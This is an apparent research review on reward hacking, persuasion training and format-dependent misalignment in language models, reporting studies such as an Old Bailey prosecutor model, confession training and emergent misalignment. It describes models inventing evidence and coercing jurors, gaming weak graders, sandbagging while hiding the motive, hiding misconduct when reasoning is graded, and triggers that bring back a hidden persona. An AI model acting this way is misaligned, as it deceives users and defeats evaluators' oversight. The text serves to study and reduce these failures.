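A limit on content can be one criterion in a training rubric, a weighted checklist that a grader model uses to score answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different developers checked the results but had no influence on training.

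At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), never stated what the criterion required (35%), or was only roughly on the right subject (29%). Graders could make all three mistakes when applying a rule such as "states the main argument against its conclusion".

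Even the stronger grader didn't guarantee better answers. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria that reward an answer for including something were associated with longer answers and higher claim density. Claim density was the feature most consistently correlated with persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a checklist meant to improve answers could make them more persuasive, though Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for that link is only correlational.

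*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a controlled testbed where researchers study such weaknesses by planting known biases in the grader.

### Training a model to win convictions

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade and recorded which tactics the models adopted. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and kept 100 for testing. The model being trained played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of evidence. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, played a juror who couldn't see the list.

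The prosecutor had three rounds to argue for conviction. Its reward was the increase, from start to finish, in the probability the juror assigned to guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror began at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

The researchers used an auditing model to check for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. Four of these are distortive, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive, such as telling the juror what to believe, threatening them or misstating the burden of proof.

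After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. Qwen3-4B's average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The prosecutors also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics per trial. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and nearly every trial contained at least one. The models also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings where they had not trained.

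In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. When the juror wanted stronger proof, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The trial took place in 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

The researchers prompted the prosecutor to be honest and to choose from the listed evidence, but nothing else enforced this. They also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which gave the prosecutor an unusually strong incentive to invent evidence. A program that matched each claim to a numbered item would have removed much of that incentive.

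Honest tactics could also have earned reward, because the reward didn't distinguish between permitted and prohibited tactics. Across 8,800 conversations, the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in belief included misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe, but also some permitted ones, such as logical argument. These associations hold after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model, but they don't prove that any one tactic moved the juror.

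Some of the inventions were unintentional. Wei and colleagues gave the models invented claims and asked whether they were accurate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false, and they made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

### Prompts, demonstrations and penalties

The researchers then tried to keep the persuasion and remove the misconduct. They first gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In some versions, they also trained it beforehand on 614 conversations without misaligned tactics, written either by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic that the auditor found. The table shows the change in misaligned tactics per trial.

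| Measure | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before persuasion training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own clean conversations | Before persuasion training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean conversations | Before persuasion training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Prompt and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's conversations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

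Without the penalty, the improvements in the first three rows faded within 100 steps of persuasion training, as the models went back to misaligned tactics. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's conversations kept part of the benefit. In one trial, Qwen3-4B's reasoning listed the forbidden tactics and included a promise to avoid false claims, but its argument relied on a letter that didn't exist.

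The penalty worked better but made the models less persuasive. With only the prompt and penalty, the average shift in belief grew by 27% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 76% and 132% with the plain prompt and no penalty.

Coercive tactics fell more than distortive ones. One possible reason is that a model can easily stop telling a juror what to believe, but it can't avoid inventions it doesn't detect. The form of the penalty may also matter, because it depends only on whether a tactic appears at all. A prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can therefore invent five more without increasing the penalty.

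After the researchers trained the models to detect invented claims, the models did so almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

None of the 11 forbidden tactics covers leaving out inconvenient evidence, since choosing what to reveal was the prosecutor's job. In the case of the stolen clothes, one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room. A model trained with the penalty relied mainly on real evidence but didn't mention her testimony in its first two rounds, and the juror's belief in guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.82. This omission resembles the paltering in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop.

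The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement could come from tactics it misses. In a check of 30 conversations, some from models trained with the penalty, people agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts. But they had already seen the verdicts they were reviewing, which may have raised agreement. The jurors were also language models, and the largest prosecutor had only 14 billion parameters.

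### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning has led some models to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. Developers can avoid creating that incentive by showing the reasoning only to auditors whose opinions don't affect the rating.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not graded directly. The researchers gave monitoring models its reasoning, a separate self-report, or both. In many cases the monitors did worse with the self-report than with the reasoning, though the tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, not misconduct. This suggests that ungraded reasoning can be informative. The tests included no model whose reasoning had been graded, so they don't show how much grading would have reduced that value.

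### Rewarding a separate confession

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the developer asks the model to add a confession after its main answer, listing the instructions it should have followed, assessing whether it followed each one, and noting any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that earned points by cheating keeps them when it reports the cheating.

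OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, scheming and gaming tests. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. If it had misbehaved in a quarter of its answers, for example, it would have concealed or missed about 18% of the violations.

One experiment limited form by requiring a model to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged the result. During training, the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at noticing violations. The same judge assessed the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

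Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. A false confession may also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one earns more if the judge accepts it more often than that, which is likely because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

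This argument is strongest for admissions. A judge who reads "I followed every instruction" can't verify it without checking the whole answer, which was the original difficulty. According to OpenAI, most missed violations came from genuine confusion. A model like Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, which could no longer recognise its own inventions, might therefore sincerely report that it had invented nothing. The listed tests also didn't include persuading an evaluator.

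Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. The training made the model more likely to identify its misbehaviour as a failure rather than report uncertainty. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but omitted that it did so to stay below a score at which developers would refuse to deploy it.

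Confessions report misconduct without preventing it. A developer who penalises the main answer for what the model confesses would remove the separation that gives the model an incentive to confess honestly.

### Checking a limit without training on it

A developer can also grade answers against a rule without using the grade in training. The auditor's grades were used this way in the Old Bailey runs that had no penalty, where they revealed the growth in invented evidence but did not stop it.

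Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* how a developer could use such a check to decide when to stop training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. The stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it for periodic tests but not for every training step.

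Using the check to choose among 30 saved versions of a model somewhat favors versions that game it, but far less than using the check as the reward throughout training. This advantage shrinks if developers keep changing the training method until results on the check improve.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the model was to produce its rubric-guided answers when it couldn't see the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' score.

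Developers could also apply the limit when evaluators rate an answer, by showing them only a shortened or rewritten version. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this.

### Changing the rule during training

Developers can collect new ratings during training and replace the reward model before the language model has exploited it too far. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is:

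k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from replacing the reward model. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Errors that every new reward model shares would remain, including any caused by evaluators falling for the same persuasive wording.

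Yang and colleagues tested a simpler change that needs no new ratings. At each step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria in each rubric, keeping at least three. They scored all the answers to a question on the same criteria so that the comparison stayed fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

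| | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, peak | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Medical, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, peak | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with all criteria, and 16.4 points with half of them dropped. On medical questions, the peak scores hardly differed, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropping criteria. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

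The method works less well when several criteria overlap. If three overlapping criteria are each dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the stronger judge's scores for every model size. The rubrics covered medicine and science, not persuasion, but rules against persuasive wording would probably overlap too. For instance, a rule against exaggeration and a rule against overconfidence reward similar cautious phrasing.

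## Do persuasive habits return when the limits are lifted?

A developer may rate a model only on short or templated answers, then release it for ordinary use, where it writes without those limits. No published experiment appears to have measured how persuasive or flattering such a model is once the limits are lifted. Experiments on related questions suggest that training under the limits may hardly change the model's open prose, and that whatever it does learn may carry over to that prose or appear only in the restricted format.

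Ratings of restricted answers don't directly measure how a model writes without restrictions. If a model can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", evaluators never see it flatter a reader or list one-sided facts, so they can't mark it down for either. Training on these ratings can still change the model's prose, because the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both kinds of output.

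### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a model picked up persuasive habits from human writing or from earlier preference training, and developers now train it under a limit.

- **The old habits stay.** Training changes which restricted answers the model prefers and leaves its prose alone. This is plausible if the limit removed the opportunity to persuade, because the model then never had to learn restraint.
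- **Restraint carries over.** The model becomes plainer everywhere. Narrow training often has broad effects on language models, and one general tendency may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each format.
- **The habit becomes tied to the format.** The model is restrained when a prompt looks like the rated ones and persuasive otherwise. This is plausible because a model can learn to treat the layout of a prompt as a cue for how to behave.

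Bad habits learned under the limits could carry over too. An engineer who hopes to hear that a beam is safe may reward the answer "safe", and a model that learns to please people with one-word answers might keep doing so in longer ones when the limits are lifted.

How developers enforce the limit could affect the outcome. In the earlier beam example, the model usually began a calculation if no template stopped it. If software blocks the calculation and training adjusts only the remaining choice, it raises this quantity:

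P("unsafe") / [P("unsafe") + P("safe")]

If training adjusts only the relative probabilities of the allowed answers, it puts no direct pressure on the model to stop explaining itself, because the probability of beginning a calculation isn't included. If training raises the ordinary probability of "unsafe", the other probabilities, including that of beginning a calculation, must fall to keep the total at 1. The model might then also write more tersely when the limits are lifted. This reasoning covers a single prompt, and in either case shared parameters could spread the effects to others.

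### Training on letters and few-word answers

The closest thing to a direct test is a small study that didn't measure persuasion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to reproduce the spread of people's answers to survey questions. One version learned from multiple-choice political questions, answered with a single letter, and another from the game show *Family Feud*, where answers are a few words long. Jo then gave the original and trained models eight open-ended prompts, 100 times each, including requests for a story, a joke and a view on the death penalty.

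Training on letters made no discernible difference to the open answers. Training on few-word answers made them shorter, and the model cut off about one story in three. It also told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. Jo attributes this to the model having learned to produce the token that ends an answer. Stopping early does not make a one-sided argument more balanced. The experiment trained the model on example answers instead of ratings, and Jo judged the results by reading them.

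Studies of knowledge show a similar gap between formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice versions alone. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, while its accuracy on open questions stayed at 26.6%.

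The strictness of the format may matter. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) converted hard open problems into easier formats and trained models on correct worked solutions to them. On the original open problems, the model trained with four choices scored 11.1%, the one with ten choices 15.5%, and the one that filled in blanks 18.9%. If behavior follows the same pattern, training with a word limit would affect open prose more than training with a closed answer list. But neither study measured whether models present answers fairly, which is different from knowing them.

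Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often uses only one format. For example, the sycophancy experiment in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models to ignore a user's wrong suggestion on multiple-choice questions, then tested them on other multiple-choice questions.

### When the prompt asks for brevity

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait that appears in its training examples. Developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the trait, then remove the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals.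 Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the model needs to change its general behaviour less to fit the examples.

Training with a prompt that says "answer in at most 50 words" could likewise keep a model from learning to be brief when it isn't asked to be. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tests something similar. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both brief and playful. When the training prompts asked only for a response, the model became briefer and more playful. When they asked for a brief response, the model became almost as playful, but its answers to ordinary prompts were hardly any briefer than before training.

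Wichers and colleagues describe the spread of a trait with a factor k, which is the change on ordinary prompts divided by the change on prompts with the instruction. If the untrained model scores T₁ for a trait when it follows the instruction, and training moves that score to T₂, then:

change on ordinary prompts = k(T₂ − T₁)

One study compared eight traits, including confidence and enthusiasm, in four training set-ups. In nearly all cases, a trait changed by about as much without the instruction as with it.

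In an invented example, a model scores 60 out of 100 for persuasiveness in open prose and 25 when the prompt limits it to 50 words. If k is 1 and training lowers the restricted score to 20, the open score falls only to 55, because most of the reduction in the restricted score came from the limit and training had little left to change. If evaluators instead reward the more persuasive short answers and the restricted score rises to 40, the open score rises to 75. The model's long answers would then be more manipulative than before training, even though its short ones looked harmless.

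The evidence for k is narrow. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training answers, learned from them and scored the results, and nobody measured whether the text changed a reader's mind. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, and left reinforcement learning for later work.

Their other experiments suggest that this method works best when the instruction strongly brings out the trait in the untrained model. The correlation between how strongly the instruction did this and how well the method worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four settings where they could measure it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad medical advice or broader misconduct often failed to bring out that behavior, possibly because the model refused. Most models readily shorten an answer on request, however, so training with a stated word limit may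 well teach a model no lasting habit of brevity.

Reducing a model's praise also doesn't always stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant praised them and agreed. The model then agreed with wrong solutions too. Adding a request for praise to the training prompts made the trained model praise people less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. Telling it during training to behave as if the user's solution were correct reduced the false agreement. That instruction was much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond", so small differences in a limit's wording could matter.

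### Misconduct that returns with a template

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The habit had spread to open prose, but it was much stronger when the prompt resembled a coding task, with a rate of 65% compared with 20% on ordinary prompts (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites separate work by Dickson that also found that misalignment rates depend heavily on the format of the response.

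Dubiński and colleagues then mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might to dilute bad data. They asked the trained models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the tests, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to write its answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a line of code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

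| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Ordinary prompt | Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the models were safe. But the template alone brought the misconduct back, even though it contained nothing about harm.

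This is strong evidence that a model can learn to behave differently in different formats, but a format limit would reverse the setup by pairing the template with good behavior. In the experiment, the bad examples used the template, and the model behaved well in open prose because the training data contained many good open answers. A developer who rates only templated answers would supply no such examples, so the experiment doesn't imply that open prose would become worse than it already was.

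A model can learn to link a behavior to an output format from very little data. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset that combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to enclose the reply in start and end markers. A model trained on this dataset normally behaves well and calls itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asks for the markers, it often adopts the Hitler persona and gives misaligned answers.

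Commercial models have milder versions of the problem. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for prompts where a model applies a normal behaviour in the wrong situation. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers found comparable failures in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, and most persisted after small changes of wording. For Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public, they traced many failures to accidental patterns in separate batches of data. Ratings of templated answers would be another such batch. Because the tool searches for failures, its results don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

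### Training in chat, behaviour elsewhere

The situation most like a format limit comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned reward hacking, or earning reward through flaws in how a task is scored. The models became misaligned more broadly, and the researchers then gave them ordinary preference training for safety on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks.

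Evaluators in that study rated only chat responses, much as evaluators using a template would rate only templated ones. The models' chat responses improved, but they kept much of their old behaviour on agentic tasks. The comparison is imperfect because agentic tasks differ from chat in tools, goals and stakes as well as format. The models had also learned their bad habits on programming tasks, which are closer to agentic work than to conversation.

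A simpler experiment was more encouraging. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. With the Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template but far below the 25.0% for the model trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and good conversations. The good conduct it learned in open chat had mostly carried over to the template. The order of training may explain part of the difference, because a model that sees both kinds of data together can learn to tell them apart, while later training may overwrite earlier training. This is only a guess, since the amounts of good data also differed.

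In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and this too led to broader misalignment. This is a reason to worry about a model that learns to game evaluators inside a template, even if each templated answer does little damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, a GPT-4o model trained on reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, although an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona had become more active.

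Inoculation prompting reduces this spread. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts in three kinds of training, including training on reward-hacking examples. This made the models much less misaligned when they were tested without that line. In Anthropic's training, telling models that reward hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%.

But the added instruction can later trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and excluded one in which the method failed. With no system prompt, the other nine hardly ever called themselves Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. With the instruction restored, the nine did so nearly 100% of the time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters"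 brought the persona back in many cases.

A stated word limit could become a trigger in the same way. If a model learned persuasive tricks under "answer in at most 50 words", a user who writes "keep it short" might bring them out, even if they never appeared in tests on ordinary prompts. The effect may be weaker in modern preference training, where models learn from their own answers and from written reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the original instruction was 11.6% instead of 21.6%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that included written reasoning, it was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning.

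### An experiment to separate the outcomes

Researchers could start with a model whose free-form prose already misleads people and train copies of it on the same set of questions with known answers.

| Copy | What determines the reward | Does the prompt mention the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No further training | – |
| Open prose | Ratings of unrestricted answers | – |
| Stated limit | Ratings of answers up to 50 words | Yes |
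| Unstated limit | The same ratings, minus a penalty for extra words | No |
| Closed list | Ratings of "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell" | Yes |
| Correctness only | Whether an answer of up to 50 words is right | Yes |

The last copy separates the effect of writing briefly from the effect of pleasing evaluators. Domingues and colleagues use a similar control, a second model trained on the same prompts with good answers. Comparing the stated and unstated limits would test whether mentioning a limit keeps the model's restraint from carrying over to outputs without one.

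The researchers would then test every copy on new questions with two kinds of prompt. One is an ordinary request for an explanation. The other copies the wording and layout of the training prompts but removes the length limit, for example by using a template with an unlimited "reasons" field. Without this second test, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model's habits had stayed the same or whether it had learned restraint that depends on the format.

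The main measure should be how often people with limited time accept a wrong answer. Training may change which questions a copy gets wrong, so the comparison should use only questions that every copy gets wrong. Claim density would help explain any difference. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses two existing sycophancy tests that would fit here. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, and ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects a user's self-image, compared with human replies.

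A copy that writes less might seem restrained only because its responses are shorter, so length needs to be tested separately. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, sycophancy scores rose with response length. The correlation was 0.18 overall and 0.55 for prompts that applied pressure from an authority, but it was negative for prompts that sought personal validation. Researchers could run each test twice, once with a fixed length of about 200 words and once with no length instruction.

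Suppose evaluators accept 50% of the untrained copy's wrong answers with either prompt. The possible outcomes for a copy trained under a limit would then look like this, with invented figures:

| Outcome | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that resembles training |
|---|---|---|
| Old habits stay | 50% | 50% |
| Restraint carries over | 35% | 35% |
| Restraint is tied to the format | 50% | 35% |
| New persuasive habits carry over | 65% | 65% |
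| New persuasive habits are tied to the format | 50% | 65% |

Real results could fall in between. If acceptance fell from 50% to 35% with familiar prompts but only to 45% with ordinary ones, a third of the restraint would have carried over (5 points out of 15).

The researchers would need about 340 independent judgements of wrong answers for each copy and prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that restraint is tied to the format. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because results can vary between runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seed, and under one system prompt some never called themselves Hitler while others did so 90% of the time.

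If persuasive habits persist, developers could try rating a small share of answers in open prose. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 30% of questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. Its accuracy on open questions rose from 26.6% to 30.7%, about half the gain from using every format for every question. Open prose could fool evaluators again, so for that share developers would do best to choose questions whose answers they already know.
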